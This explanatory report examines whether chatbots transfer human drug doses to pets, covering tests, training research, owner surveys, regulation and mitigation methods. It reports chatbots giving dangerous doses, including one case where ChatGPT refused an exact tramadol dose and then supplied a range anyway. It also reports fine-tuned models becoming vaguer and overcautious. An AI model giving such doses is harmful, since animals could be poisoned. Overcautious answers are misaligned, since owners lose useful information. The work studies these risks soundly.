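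Human medical knowledge would have improved the answer about theophylline, a drug that opens the airways. ChatGPT calculated the dose from the cat's full weight of 8.2 kg. Plumb's bases it on lean body weight and warns that immediate-release and extended-release products are not interchangeable. Doctors take the same precautions with people, because theophylline spreads poorly into fat and the toxic dose is not far above the effective one. If the cat's lean weight were 5 kg, ChatGPT's dose would be 64% too high.

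ChatGPT's first answer about cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system, agreed with the reference. When Plumb's asked whether the dose should be higher, ChatGPT raised it to 7–10 mg/kg and said many skin specialists start near the top of that range. Doctors usually give people with skin disease 2.5–5 mg/kg a day, so the new answer was further from the human dose than the first.

The prednisone answer is a better candidate for negative transfer, because prednisone and prednisolone are interchangeable in people. But dogs also convert prednisone to prednisolone, and vets often prescribe it for dogs with allergies. The paracetamol answer is similarly ambiguous, because vets may recommend low doses for dogs, according to VCA Canada's *Acetaminophen Poisoning Alert for Dogs and Cats*. The dosing interval could help identify the source of such an answer, because it is longer for dogs than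 for people. ChatGPT may also have given a dose because the question asked for one.

Plumb's, which sells the competing reference, does not name the version of ChatGPT or state how many questions it asked. Its five examples show that ChatGPT can make such mistakes, but readers can't estimate the error rate without knowing whether Plumb's asked five questions or a hundred. No independent group seems to have repeated the test.

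### A case where ChatGPT rejected the human rule

ChatGPT has also given safe advice where the human rule would have been dangerous. In Vetster's *Can ChatGPT be trusted for pet health advice?*, one of the company's vets reviewed ChatGPT's answers to common questions from pet owners. The vet stayed logged out to reduce the chance that earlier conversations would affect the answers. One question was whether a dog could have some of its owner's pain reliever, and how much to give.

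ChatGPT advised against human painkillers in general, although the question invited it to give a dose. It named ibuprofen, naproxen and paracetamol as dangerous, listed some veterinary painkillers, and told the owner to call a vet or a poison line if the dog had swallowed a human painkiller. It also correctly identified many of the foods that cats and dogs should not eat in reply to another question.

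The vet objected that ChatGPT had called paracetamol unsafe for dogs in all circumstances. This warning was too strong, whereas a model that followed the human rule would have given one that was too weak. The vet also wanted a warning about combination products, in which a second ingredient may be more dangerous than the painkiller. Another answer included the invented detail that the owner's cat was a Bengal, an error unrelated to human medicine.

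Vetster sells online vet appointments, so it too has a reason to publicise ChatGPT's faults, and it does not say which version it tested either. Its results do not contradict Plumb's, because one painkiller question was about a dog and the other about a cat. ChatGPT might still do worse with a less well-known danger than ibuprofen, but its ibuprofen answer rules out the strongest form of the third premise, that ChatGPT always gives the answer that would be right for a human.

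### How a common fact can suppress a rare one

The third premise has a plausible mechanism. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model can replace a rare fact with a common one even if every statement in its training text is true. For example, when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered "Kim Jong Un". His name was so strongly associated with North Korea that the word "singer" had too little effect.

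To study this under controlled conditions, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial sequences of tokens. The sequences came in two kinds that shared some tokens, while the remaining tokens determined the correct ending. One kind appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. The researchers measured how often a model gave the common ending to the rare sequence, and divided that by how often it gave the common ending where it was correct. The resulting rate, *R*, rose with the logarithm of the frequency ratio, *P*:

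*R* = *α* log(*P*/*P*c)

*α* and *P*c are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. With base-10 logarithms, each tenfold increase in *P* adds *α* to *R*. As an invented example, suppose *R* is 0.2 when the common kind is 10 times as frequent and 0.4 when it is 100 times as frequent. Then *α* is 0.2, and the formula predicts an *R* of 0.6 at 1,000 times. An *R* of 1 would mean the model gives the common ending as often when it is wrong as when it is right.

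For paracetamol, the common sequence would be a question about a child, and the rare one would be the same question about a cat. The formula predicts more human answers as passages about people increasingly outnumber those about cats. Zhang and colleagues found that *R* also rose with the logarithm of another ratio, the total length of the shared and distinguishing tokens divided by the length of the distinguishing ones. If "cat" is the one distinguishing token, this ratio is 50 in a message of 50 tokens and 10 in a message of 10. An owner who mentions the cat once in a long message might therefore be more likely to get a human dose.

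*R* also rose with model size, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to larger models generalising more strongly from common patterns. The largest model they used had 13 billion weights, so the trend may not extend to leading chatbots. Larger models tend to answer veterinary questions better overall. In *PetQA*, the test of questions from Korean dog and cat owners, factuality generally rose with size among models of the same family.

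These experiments are good evidence of causation, because the researchers controlled the training text and counted only the wrong answers that matched the common fact. But artificial tokens carry no meaning, so a model can learn only which ones occur together. A real model's training text also includes material about poisoned cats, weak liver enzymes and antidotes, which connects cats with danger. For paracetamol, warnings about cats may outnumber passages that state a dose for them. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect of frequency in OLMo, a model whose training text is public, but they did not test drugs or animals.

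A model may still have learned a fact it fails to use. Zhang and colleagues developed a method called CoDA, which hides words in a question to see how the model's predictions change. It then strengthens the influence of words the model has neglected. CoDA improved factuality on their own test by 27.9% without further training. If it led a model to warn against giving a drug to a cat instead of providing a dose, that would suggest the model had learned about the danger but more common knowledge had suppressed it.

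Research on proteins offers an analogy. In *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation*, Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko (2026) trained a small language model to read a protein's sequence and name its species and function. The model identified the right species for 40.4% of 1,444 test proteins. When it was wrong, it tended to name the species most common in the training data, especially humans. For one pig protein, it described the function correctly but named the species as human.

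Many proteins do the same job in different species, so a description of the human version is often right for the pig version too. Knowledge of one species therefore helped the model describe a protein's function, but even when it described the function perfectly, it named the right species only half the time.

The analogy is limited because the protein model had to work out the species from the sequence, while a chatbot can read the word "cat". When the sequence leaves the species unclear, the most common one is a reasonable guess. The finding is therefore more relevant when an owner forgets to mention the animal. Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko also identified the bias by reading a language model's comments on low-scoring answers.

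### Human medical text and veterinary records

Much of what a model learns about human medicine, such as the antidote for paracetamol poisoning, also applies to animals. A model without human medical knowledge might avoid some dangerous answers but make many other mistakes.

*Fine-tuning foundational models to code diagnoses from veterinary health records* shows that a model built on human medical text can do well with veterinary notes. Researchers at Colorado State University further trained 13 existing language models to assign diagnosis codes to visits at the university's veterinary hospital. They used notes from 246,473 visits, which staff had labelled with 7,739 different codes, and kept a tenth of the visits for the final test. The table gives results for nine of the models, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

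| Model | Text it had learned from before this task | Weights | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | Mostly human clinical notes and medical articles | 3.9 billion | 76.9 |
| medAlpaca | General text, then human medical questions | 6.6 billion | 74.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | General web pages | 1.6 billion | 73.7 |
| VetBERT | Human clinical notes, then veterinary notes | 108 million | 72.8 |
| BERT Base | Books and Wikipedia | 108 million | 72.2 |
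| PetBERT | General text, then veterinary notes | 108 million | 71.6 |
| Clinical ModernBERT | Human clinical notes and medical articles | 136 million | 70.8 |
| MedicalAI ClinicalBERT | Human clinical notes | 135 million | 69.5 |
| ModernBERT | Web pages, code and scientific articles | 149 million | 64.1 |

GatorTron beat VetBERT by 4.1 points and PetBERT by 5.3, but it has 36 times as many weights as either. GPT-2 XL also beat both veterinary models without any special medical training, so size probably explains much of GatorTron's lead. VetBERT's developers also started from a model trained on human clinical notes, so it is not purely veterinary.

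Among the smaller models, training on human medical text had no consistent effect. Clinical ModernBERT scored 6.7 points higher than ModernBERT, which has a similar design. MedicalAI ClinicalBERT scored 2.7 points lower than BERT Base, though it also has half as many layers. The researchers concluded that the subject of a model's original training text did not matter much for this task.

They also tried training only the final layers, with the original weights fixed. GPT-2 XL, a general model, then scored 60.7, while the medical models GatorTron, PetBERT and VetBERT scored 23.6, 21.3 and 12.7. This suggests that a model's design mattered more here than whether its training text was about people or animals.

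The task was much easier than giving drug advice because the vet had already written down the diagnosis. GatorTron scored 76.4 when given only the diagnosis section, and just half a point more when also given the vet's assessment. It mainly had to match a written diagnosis to a code from a system that covers both people and animals. A closed fracture, for example, has the same code in a horse as in a person. Almost every case therefore resembled an agreement item, where human knowledge gives the right answer. GatorTron scored 79.7 on poisonings, but recognising a poisoning that a vet has recorded is very different from predicting which drug will cause one.

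### MedGemma compared with Gemma

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between Gemma-3-27B, a general model from Google, and two versions of MedGemma-27B, which have extra training in human medicine. One version handles only text, and the other, called multimodal, also handles images. *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) says that the text-only version got its medical training in the last stages of development. Google used nearly 200,000 questions from medical exams, research summaries and health websites, and had a larger model write about 200,000 more. MedGemma then learned to imitate the larger model's answers. Training for image tasks used material such as chest X-rays, tissue samples and photographs of skin.

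This extra training improved performance in human medicine, which is necessary for a useful comparison. *MedGemma Technical Report* reports gains of 2.6 to 10% over the Gemma base models on medical image questions from a source that Google had not used in training.

*PetQA* tested all three models on the same questions in Korean and in English translation. The table shows their factuality scores, which measure agreement with a vet's answer.

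| Questions | Gemma-3-27B | MedGemma, text-only | MedGemma, multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written, Korean | 0.519 | 0.546 | 0.503 |
| Written, English | 0.485 | 0.515 | 0.487 |
| With images, Korean | 0.496 | Not applicable | 0.442 |
| With images, English | 0.452 | Not applicable | 0.414 |

On written questions, the text-only version of MedGemma beat Gemma by 0.027 in Korean and 0.030 in English. The multimodal version scored 0.016 lower than Gemma in Korean and about the same in English. On questions with images, it scored lower than Gemma by 0.054 in Korean and 0.038 in English. The English results make it less likely that the differences came from how well each model handles Korean, but they are not an independent replication because the questions and the vets' answers were the same.

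Medical training does not seem to have made the text-only version worse at diagnosing animals. On Korean diagnosis questions, it ranked second among all the models at naming the conditions in the vet's answer, and Gemma ranked third.

The differences in factuality may partly reflect how much each model wrote. In Korean, the text-only version included about as many of the vet's points as Gemma did (recall was 0.650 compared with 0.646). Its advantage came from precision (0.517 compared with 0.475), meaning that a smaller share of its answer went beyond what the vet had written. On image questions, the multimodal version's precision was 0.075 lower than Gemma's, but its recall was only 0.018 lower. Lower precision does not necessarily mean more mistakes about animals, because true statements that the vet did not include also reduce it.

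The image results are still the best sign of harm in this comparison. A model trained on images of human skin might misjudge a lump under a dog's fur, which would be negative transfer. But the extra training could also have made MedGemma worse at interpreting ordinary photographs of any kind, since medical images look very different from an owner's snapshots.

Further veterinary training put MedGemma ahead of Gemma on image questions. After *PetQA* trained both models on other vets' answers from the same website, the multimodal MedGemma's factuality score in Korean rose from 0.442 to 0.476, while Gemma's fell from 0.496 to 0.433. MedGemma also scored higher on written questions after this training, with 0.518 to Gemma's 0.507. Its human medical training may therefore have given it a better basis for learning about animals, even though it did worse at first. However, the judge rated both models'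 answers much less helpful after the training, so MedGemma's higher factuality score does not mean that it gave better advice overall.

These results do not support the idea that human medical training generally makes a model worse at veterinary medicine. They are weaker evidence that such training helps, because MedGemma also learned from a larger model's answers, which could have improved its reasoning or its style. A fairer comparison would include a third model trained on the same larger model's answers to non-medical questions. The results also apply only to the first generation of MedGemma, and Google has since described a newer one in *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Mahvar and colleagues, 2026).

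As with exam scores, the average could hide harm in the few questions about drugs that are safe for people but dangerous for the animal. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 written questions in *PetQA* were of this kind, and medical training caused MedGemma to give the human answer to 10 of them. Even if its factuality score on those 10 questions fell from 0.52 to zero, its average would drop by only 0.0026, about a tenth of the text-only version's lead over Gemma. MedGemma could therefore be better than Gemma at veterinary questions in general and still be more likely to recommend paracetamol for a cat.

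Anyone can download MedGemma and Gemma, so researchers could compare their error rates on conflict and agreement items. If MedGemma made more mistakes than Gemma on the conflict items but not on the agreement items, human medical training would be the most likely cause.

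## How wrong advice reaches an animal

The fourth premise is that people act on a chatbot's wrong answer and animals come to harm. For that to happen, an owner has to ask about a drug, get a dangerous answer, believe it, have the drug at home and give it, and then get help too late or not at all. Surveys show that a minority of owners ask chatbots about their pets, and one small study suggests that people find the answers convincing. There is very little evidence on the later steps, and no one seems to have published a case of an animal poisoned on a chatbot's advice.

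In the earlier invented example, 500 owners received a dangerous answer and a fifth of them acted on it, so 100 animals would get a dangerous dose. That could happen if 80% of the owners believed the answer, half of the believers had the drug at home, and half of those gave it without asking anyone else (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2). If 88% believed the answer, the number of animals would rise only to 110, but if one in ten believers had the drug at home instead of half, it would fall to 20.

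### How many owners ask a chatbot

The best figures on how many pet owners use AI for advice come from the RSPCA's *Animal Kindness Index 2026*, an annual survey by three British animal charities. In March 2026, the polling company YouGov questioned 5,619 UK adults, about half of whom owned a pet. Of the owners, 10% turned to AI tools such as ChatGPT for advice and support on looking after their pet. Vets were the most common source, at 64%, followed by the internet at 38% and family and friends at 28%. AI use was highest among owners aged 25 to 34, at 17%.

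Among the owners who used AI, 62% checked symptoms when a pet was unwell, 49% asked about behaviour and 30% asked about diet, so about 6% of all owners used AI to check symptoms. The charities give no figure for questions about medicines, which matter most here. The equestrian magazine Horse & Hound describes the 10% of owners who used AI as doing so "routinely", but the published survey does not include how often they used it.

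Vets give a slightly higher estimate. In a British Veterinary Association (BVA) survey, reported in recruitment company Zenopa's article *BVA Launches AI Toolkit to Tackle Client Self-Diagnosis* (2026), vets estimated that about one in seven clients used AI in caring for their animals. About two-thirds of the vets knew of clients who had tried to diagnose a problem with it. Some clients also used AI to research treatments or to decide whether an animal needed treatment before they booked an appointment. The vets were estimating other people's habits, and they would not meet an owner who followed a chatbot's advice and never came in.

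Owners with little money may be the most exposed to a wrong answer, because an owner who can't afford a consultation is less likely to have a vet correct it. In the RSPCA survey, 5% of owners had sought pet health advice from AI in the past year because of financial pressure. Only 52% of owners with incomes up to £20,000 asked vets for advice, compared with 75% of those with £60,000 or more.

The RSPCA also reports an 8% fall in Google searches for "Can I give my dog paracetamol?" and suggests that more owners now know the danger. Some owners may also have started asking chatbots instead, and it is not possible to tell from search data which explanation is right.

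A chatbot may warn an owner and still supply a dose. Venit (2025), in *Regulatory Considerations of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Medicine*, a presentation for American regulators, gives an example in which someone asked ChatGPT for a dog's dose of tramadol. ChatGPT first refused to give an exact dose and stressed the need for a vet. It then listed a typical range of 1–5 mg/kg every 8 to 12 hours, labelled as general information. An owner who already had tramadol at home could ignore the refusal and give a dose from that range.

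### Whether owners believe the answer

In *Perceptions of ChatGPT- and veterinarian-generated responses to pet owners' medical questions*, a University of Edinburgh study, Griot and Ward (2026) tested how convincing a chatbot's answers are. They took two questions from an online forum where owners ask vets for advice. A vet with 25 years of experience and GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model from May 2024, each answered both questions in 150 to 250 words. They then showed the answers to 201 people without revealing their source. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 5 and said whether they trusted it.

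| | ChatGPT | Vet |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who trusted the answer | 88% | 80% |
| Structure | 4.52 | 4.03 |
| Quality | 4.28 | 4.03 |
| Empathy | 4.53 | 3.35 |

Overall, 68% of participants preferred ChatGPT's answers. The gap was widest for empathy, probably because ChatGPT acknowledged the owner's worries while the vet was brief and factual. A different vet might have written more warmly. In another study that Griot and Ward cite, veterinary educators rated students' leaflets as more empathetic than ChatGPT's.

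Griot and Ward did not check whether ChatGPT's answers were accurate, so the 88% who trusted them may have been right to. The sample was also unusual, because they recruited through veterinary school mailing lists and veterinary Facebook groups. Only 58 participants were members of the public, while 113 were vets or veterinary students.

The public rated the quality of ChatGPT's answers higher than the vets and students did, but the two groups' ratings of the human vet's answers did not differ significantly. Griot and Ward suggest that people with training noticed ChatGPT's less precise medical language. Owners might likewise miss a wrong dose that a vet would notice, though the study did not include a wrong dose.

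When asked about AI in general, 94% of participants said they would not trust it to diagnose an animal and plan its treatment without a vet. People who distrust AI in principle may still trust a clear, kind answer when they don't know its source, which could explain why this figure seems to conflict with the 88%. Chatbot users do know the source, so their trust could be lower. But an owner who asks how much painkiller to give a limping cat may not think of this as asking for a diagnosis or a treatment plan.

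A more direct test would give some owners an answer with a dangerous dose and others a correct answer, then ask each group what they would do next and measure the share who would give the drug without checking. No one seems to have run this experiment with pet owners.

### Human medicines in poison-centre records

Many homes contain these drugs, and pets often get hold of them. According to ASPCA's *Top 10 Pet Toxins of 2025*, the charity's poison line took calls about pets' exposure to more than 376,000 substances that year. Over-the-counter products for people ranked first, at 16.9%. Human prescription medicines ranked third. The ASPCA does not state their share, but it must lie between 16.4% (food and drink, ranked second) and 13.6% (chocolate, ranked fourth).

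The two human categories therefore make up 30.5% to 33.3% of the total, or roughly 115,000 to 125,000 exposures. Not all of these exposures involved medicines, because the over-the-counter category includes vitamins, dietary supplements and skin creams.

These figures can't show how many cases began with a chatbot, because the ASPCA's list sorts exposures by substance. A dog that chewed open a bottle of ibuprofen counts the same as one whose owner gave it a tablet. Accidents are common, and ASPCA's *Top 10 Toxins of 2024* mentions people who drop pills or leave painkillers within reach. A chatbot's advice to give a drug could lead only to deliberate dosing, which is the usual cause of paracetamol poisoning in cats.

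The trend over time is no more informative. Human over-the-counter medicines have topped the ASPCA's list for eight years, since before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Their share rose from 16.5% in 2024 to 16.9% in 2025, but the ASPCA attributes a significant part of the increase to skin products that became popular on social media. A few hundred cases caused by chatbots would not be noticeable in a total this large. Poison lines could start to count them by asking callers whether they gave the drug on purpose and where they got the advice.

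Some cases would never reach a poison line, because an owner who believes a dose is safe has no reason to call. In *Drug use stigma, accidental pet poisonings, and veterinary care*, a survey in Vancouver, owners ranked calling a vet clinic or hospital as their most likely first step in a hypothetical drug poisoning, but they knew the animal had been poisoned. Someone who had just given a cat paracetamol on a chatbot's advice might see it breathing fast a few hours later and blame the original illness. The delay could do more harm than the tablet alone, because vets can treat paracetamol poisoning if they see the cat in time.

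### Reported cases

As of December 2026, no published case report appears to link an animal's poisoning to a chatbot. *Diagnosis of acetaminophen and codeine poisoning in a dog using earwax analysis*, a recent report, describes a dog poisoned by human painkillers given without a vet's supervision. It attributes such cases to owners being unaware of the risks and does not indicate that a chatbot was involved.

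Bates and colleagues describe a general shortage of published poisoning cases, so the absence of cases is only weak evidence of safety. A vet treating a poisoned cat also has little reason to ask whether the owner consulted a language model, and an embarrassed owner may not mention it.

Doctors have reported such a case in a person. Bored Panda's *The First Documented Case Of ChatGPT Sending Someone To The Hospital* describes a 60-year-old man who replaced the chloride in his diet with bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He became convinced that his neighbour was making him sick. Bored Panda is a popular website, but the case appeared in a peer-reviewed medical journal. It shows that an adult can act on a chatbot's advice long enough to be poisoned, though one case can't show how often this happens.

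Evidence that chatbots have helped animals is just as thin. In a widely shared story from March 2023, a dog owner wrote on Twitter that a vet could not explain why the dog was getting worse, GPT-4 suggested an immune disease, and a second vet confirmed it. This anecdote concerns diagnosis rather than drug advice, and owners are more likely to share a dramatic success than an ordinary wrong guess. There is better evidence for a more modest benefit. Griot and Ward cite a study in which handouts written by ChatGPT and checked by specialists improved owners' understanding of diseases such as diabetes.

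### Compared with a web search or no advice

Whether chatbots do more harm than good depends on what owners would have done without them. Suppose 1,000 owners ask about paracetamol for a cat, and the chatbot tells 100 of them how much to give and warns the other 900 against it. If they all follow the advice, 100 cats get the drug. If 300 of the owners would have given it without the chatbot, 200 fewer cats get it. If only 20 would have, 80 more cats get it. No survey seems to have measured the real numbers.

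Web searches have caused similar trouble. MRCVSonline, a veterinary news site, reports a British Veterinary Association survey in which 67% of vets had seen more owners challenge their recommendations using "Dr Google". One vet described owners who diagnosed their pets online and gave them human medicines before seeking help. In another survey of vets, reported by PoliticsHome, 81% had seen animals that should have come in earlier. Most of these vets suspected that owners delayed because of money and a lack of understanding, and some mentioned owners who treated pets with medicines kept at home.

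A search usually returns several pages, so an owner who finds one bad source may also see a warning from a vet. A chatbot gives a single answer, which may include a dose calculated for the pet's weight. Unlike a web page about children's doses, however, a chatbot can ask which species the patient is. Search engines now often place an AI-written summary above their results, which makes search and chatbots harder to compare. Researchers could give both the same questions about drugs and animals and count the dangerous answers, but no such comparison seems to exist.

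For some owners, the alternative to a language model is no professional advice. Vet Times' *Charity chief's guidance as owners increasingly turn to AI care advice* (2026) cites a survey by the PDSA, a British veterinary charity, which estimated that 10% of dogs, 15% of cats and 21% of rabbits were not registered with a vet. In the United States, the company Dutch estimates that 75 million owners have skipped or been refused veterinary care because of cost or access, according to Vet Times (2026). Dutch sells online consultations, so it has an interest in a high number. The American Veterinary Medical Association opposes the company's call for looser rules on such consultations, which it considers a risk to animals and the public.

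A chatbot that told these owners when to seek emergency care could be valuable. Overall, there is little sign so far that AI is replacing vets as a source of advice. MRCVSonline's *Public trusts vets over AI for pet care advice* reports that the share of owners who would go to a veterinary practice for advice rose from 60% in the RSPCA's 2025 survey to 64% in 2026. But the share who took their pet for an annual check-up fell from 71% to 68% over the same year.

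### Who is responsible

A vet who uses AI is responsible for the result. The Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons (RCVS), which regulates British vets, agreed advice on AI in April 2026. Its *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in practice* allows vets to use AI as an aid but calls it inappropriate to leave clinical decisions entirely to AI. It also says vets should question an AI tool's output as they would a research article. A vet who copied a chatbot's prednisone dose for a cat without checking it would still be responsible for the prescription.

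This advice does not cover an owner who asks a chatbot at home. The RCVS told Vet Times in July 2026 that it had "no plans" to develop further AI guidance for owners, although its Public Advisory Group had discussed the issue that spring.

The BVA, which represents vets but does not regulate them, has tried to reach owners through its members. On 26 October 2026 it launched a toolkit with a model AI policy, a charter for waiting rooms, and videos on how to talk to a client when the vet and an AI tool disagree. Almost half of the vets in the BVA's survey said their workplace had no AI policy, and about a third were unsure whether it had one. The toolkit may help a vet talk an owner out of giving an animal a human painkiller, but only if the owner comes to the clinic.

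Vet Help Direct reports that the BVA also classes triage and diagnosis as high-risk uses of AI, and automatic diagnosis and treatment as an unacceptable risk. A chatbot that prescribes for a cat with no vet involved would seem to belong in the last group, but the BVA has no power over the companies that make chatbots. The Veterinary AI Transparency Alliance's draft *AI Provider Information Framework for Veterinary Practice* (2026) calls for AI providers to tell veterinary professionals more about tools that have a greater influence on diagnosis or treatment. It does not cover what providers should tell owners.

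American regulators take a similar position and acknowledge its limits. In *Regulatory Considerations of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Medicine* (2025), the American Association of Veterinary State Boards, which represents the bodies that license vets, places responsibility entirely on the licensed vet. The FDA has no legal authority to review veterinary devices, including AI software, before they go on sale, and any review of a tool for use in people does not cover its use in animals.

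The AAVSB states that chatbots must not provide a diagnosis or treatment plan, but concedes that state boards can do little to stop them without federal oversight. Boards have more influence when a clinic runs the chatbot. In Venit's example, a clinic's booking chatbot tells an owner that a pet may have pancreatitis and should fast for 24 hours. Whether this counts as practising veterinary medicine without a licence may depend on how specific the advice is. A board could at least question the clinic's vet about it, which wouldn't be possible if the owner got the same advice from ChatGPT, because no vet would be involved.

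The AAVSB also notes that there is no established place to report errors made by veterinary AI. Without one, a developer may never learn that its chatbot gave a dangerous dose, and other owners may get the same answer.

In practice, most of the responsibility falls on the owner. Vet Times reports concern that owners who rely on AI could be prosecuted for leaving an illness untreated. None of the professional guidance settles whether a developer would owe anything to an owner whose cat died after its model gave a wrong answer.

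## Retrieval, fine-tuning, fixed warnings and answer checking

A developer who wants to stop a chatbot from giving human doses for cats can give the model veterinary text to read (retrieval), train it further on vets' answers (fine-tuning), use a separate program to block a fixed list of dangerous drugs, or check each answer before the owner sees it. No one seems to have tested these methods on drugs that are safe for people but dangerous for animals. Existing tests cover general veterinary questions or human medicine. They suggest that a fixed list would protect most dependably against known poisons, and that retrieval and fine-tuning can cause new mistakes.

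### Retrieval

If retrieval finds a formulary's warning about paracetamol and cats, the model doesn't have to rely on what it retained from training. This should help with ignorance, invented doses and outdated advice. It could also reduce negative transfer, because the fact about cats would be in the prompt.

*PetQA* tested retrieval with a reference book that vets commonly use. The software split the book into passages of about 1,000 tokens, gave each model the six closest matches and told it to ignore any that were irrelevant. Factuality, which measures agreement with a vet's answer, rose for 12 of 18 models on written questions.

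The changes were small. The largest gain was 0.021, for Gemma-2-27B, and the largest loss was 0.018, for the text-only version of MedGemma. The average gain across all 18 models was 0.001, and helpfulness fell in 10 of them. The book was in English and the questions were in Korean, which may have made the right passages harder to find.

Two answers from Gemma-3-12B show that retrieval can help or harm. One owner posted a picture of discharge from a dog that seemed to be in heat. Without the book, the model called the discharge normal bleeding. With the book, it suggested pyometra, a dangerous infection of the womb, as the vet had. Another owner asked about a bump on the back of a chihuahua's neck. The model first suggested a skin tumour, which matched the vet's answer. When retrieval supplied a passage about salivary cysts in the neck, the model's answer changed to a cyst.

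Retrieval often returns irrelevant passages in human medicine too. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, asked 18 medical experts to judge the passages that a typical retrieval system found for 200 questions. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passages among them. The factuality of GPT-4o's answers fell from 68% to 62% with retrieval.

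Models also left out essential facts when the search failed to find them. Llama-3.1-8B covered 46.7% of these facts without retrieval and 39.4% with it. A chatbot that would normally warn an owner about paracetamol might drop the warning if the search returned six passages about arthritis.

Kim and colleagues improved retrieval by having the system rewrite each question before searching and then filter out irrelevant passages. All nine models they tested scored higher on medical questions with this version than with ordinary retrieval. But the two strongest models did no better than they did without retrieval, so retrieval may help a leading chatbot little on topics it already knows well, though it might help more with an obscure drug in ferrets.

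### When the model has the right passage

A model may keep its wrong answer even when given a correct passage. In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) asked eight models yes-or-no questions about human health, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. The models answered without a document, then with a web page that supported the right answer, and then with one that supported the wrong answer. The test used 920 pairs of pages. The table shows the share of correct answers for three of the models.

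| Model | No document | Correct document | Wrong document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% |

When Llama-3.1-8B's first answer was wrong, its answer after reading a correct document was still wrong 66.5% of the time. For Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama with further medical training, the figure was 38.3%.

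Llama also switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 15.3% of all cases after reading a correct document, so these figures may not show that a model holds on to false beliefs. Llama probably had trouble using the pages, which averaged more than 2,000 words. GPT-4o had much less trouble: it was wrong 22.5% of the time without a document and 2.5% with a correct one, so at most a ninth of its initial errors could have remained.

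For a strong model, following a wrong document may therefore be a bigger danger than ignoring a right one. GPT-4o lost 13 percentage points when the document was wrong. The prompt told the models to answer from the document, which explains part of the drop, but retrieval systems often give similar instructions.

### When the passage is about a dog

Suppose an owner asks how much paracetamol to give a 4 kg cat. The search could return any of these invented passages:

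| Passage | Likely risk |
|---|---|
| "Paracetamol is poisonous to cats at any dose." | The model may still give a dose |
| "Dogs can receive 10 mg/kg every 12 hours." | The model may use the dog's dose |
| "Small animals can receive 10 mg/kg every 12 hours." | The model may assume that this includes cats |
| "Paracetamol relieves pain and fever." | The model must rely on its training |

The second and third passages could both lead to a dose of 40 mg, or 10 mg/kg, which is enough to make some cats ill.

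Models often accept claims in a passage even when they are absurd. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatment in reports of real medical trials with something else, including poisons such as mustard gas. They then asked nine models how well the treatment had worked. Even with a prompt that encouraged scepticism, no model's share of "uncertain" answers rose by more than 13 percentage points on average.

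A dose meant for a dog is far more plausible than mustard gas, so a model has less reason to doubt it. But a passage about dogs contains a mismatch with the question that the model could notice, whereas the altered reports named the same substance as the question.

The passage about "small animals" resembles a problem that *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) studied in five small models. Some questions asked which species an animal eats, preys on, lives on as a parasite or pollinates. The models could choose one of five species or answer that there was not enough information. Some pages named the right species, some named only its genus or family (broader groups), and others named none of these.

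A page that mentioned neither made three of the models decline 12.1 percentage points more often than with no page. A page that named only the broader group made them decline 2.3 points less often, and most of the extra answers were wrong. Only 22 to 28% of all the answers the models gave when given such a page were right, compared with 20% for guessing. On similar questions about which diseases a drug treats, about half were right.

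To check the cause, Rayeed and colleagues took pages that named the right species and either replaced its name with that of the broader group or deleted the sentence. The models declined to answer 27.7 percentage points less often after the replacement than after the deletion, so the broad name itself encouraged guessing.

Simple fixes did not work. The models were often confident in their wrong guesses, and a model with 14 billion weights did no better than one with 7 billion. On the drug questions, telling the models to decline when the page named only a broad category made them more cautious, but it also lowered their share of correct answers by 6.3 points on pages that contained the exact answer.

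No one seems to have repeated this experiment with veterinary drugs, and leading chatbots are much larger. They can also identify a cat as a small animal, so their mistake would be to apply a general statement as if it had no exceptions.

A developer can deal with part of the problem by labelling every passage with its species and discarding those about species other than the patient's before the model reads them. Each passage needs its own label, because splitting a book into pieces can separate a dose from the heading "Dogs". A general relevance filter is not enough. The one Kartáč and colleagues used to collect sources kept "partially relevant" articles, which included articles on the right condition in a different species. It rated articles on human medicine lower, so it would have removed many human doses but kept a dog's dose when the patient was a cat.

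### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it could help with habitual mistakes, such as giving a dose whenever an owner asks for one. *PetQA* fine-tuned 14 models on 6,076 written questions with vets' answers. Factuality fell in 11 of them, rose in two and stayed the same in one. Helpfulness fell in all 14, by an average of about 1.6 points on the five-point scale.

The models had learned to write like the vets without learning much more veterinary medicine. Their wording became more similar to the vets' in every case. A review of 100 Qwen3-VL-32B answers to questions with images found that fine-tuning had made them shorter, more generic and more cautious. For example, one owner asked whether a dog's X-rays looked normal after a seizure. The original model described the spine and knees. The fine-tuned version said only that the X-ray was of limited use and that the owner should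 consider an MRI.

The training method helps explain this, because fine-tuning rewards a model for predicting each word of a vet's answer. The vets wrote short replies, averaging about 120 tokens, to people whose animals they could not examine. All 6,076 examples therefore taught the model to be brief and careful, but only a few could have taught it about any particular drug. The developers had already removed answers that merely told the owner to visit a clinic, so those cannot be the main cause.

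Some of the fall in factuality may come from missing facts rather than false ones, because shorter answers cover fewer of the vet's points. Omissions can also be dangerous, for example if an answer about a cat's sore leg no longer warns the owner against human painkillers.

These results do not rule out fine-tuning. In *HealthContradict*, Meditron3-8B used correct documents better than the Llama model it came from, and wrong ones misled it less. Another medically trained model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, also used correct documents better than its base model, but wrong ones misled it more often.

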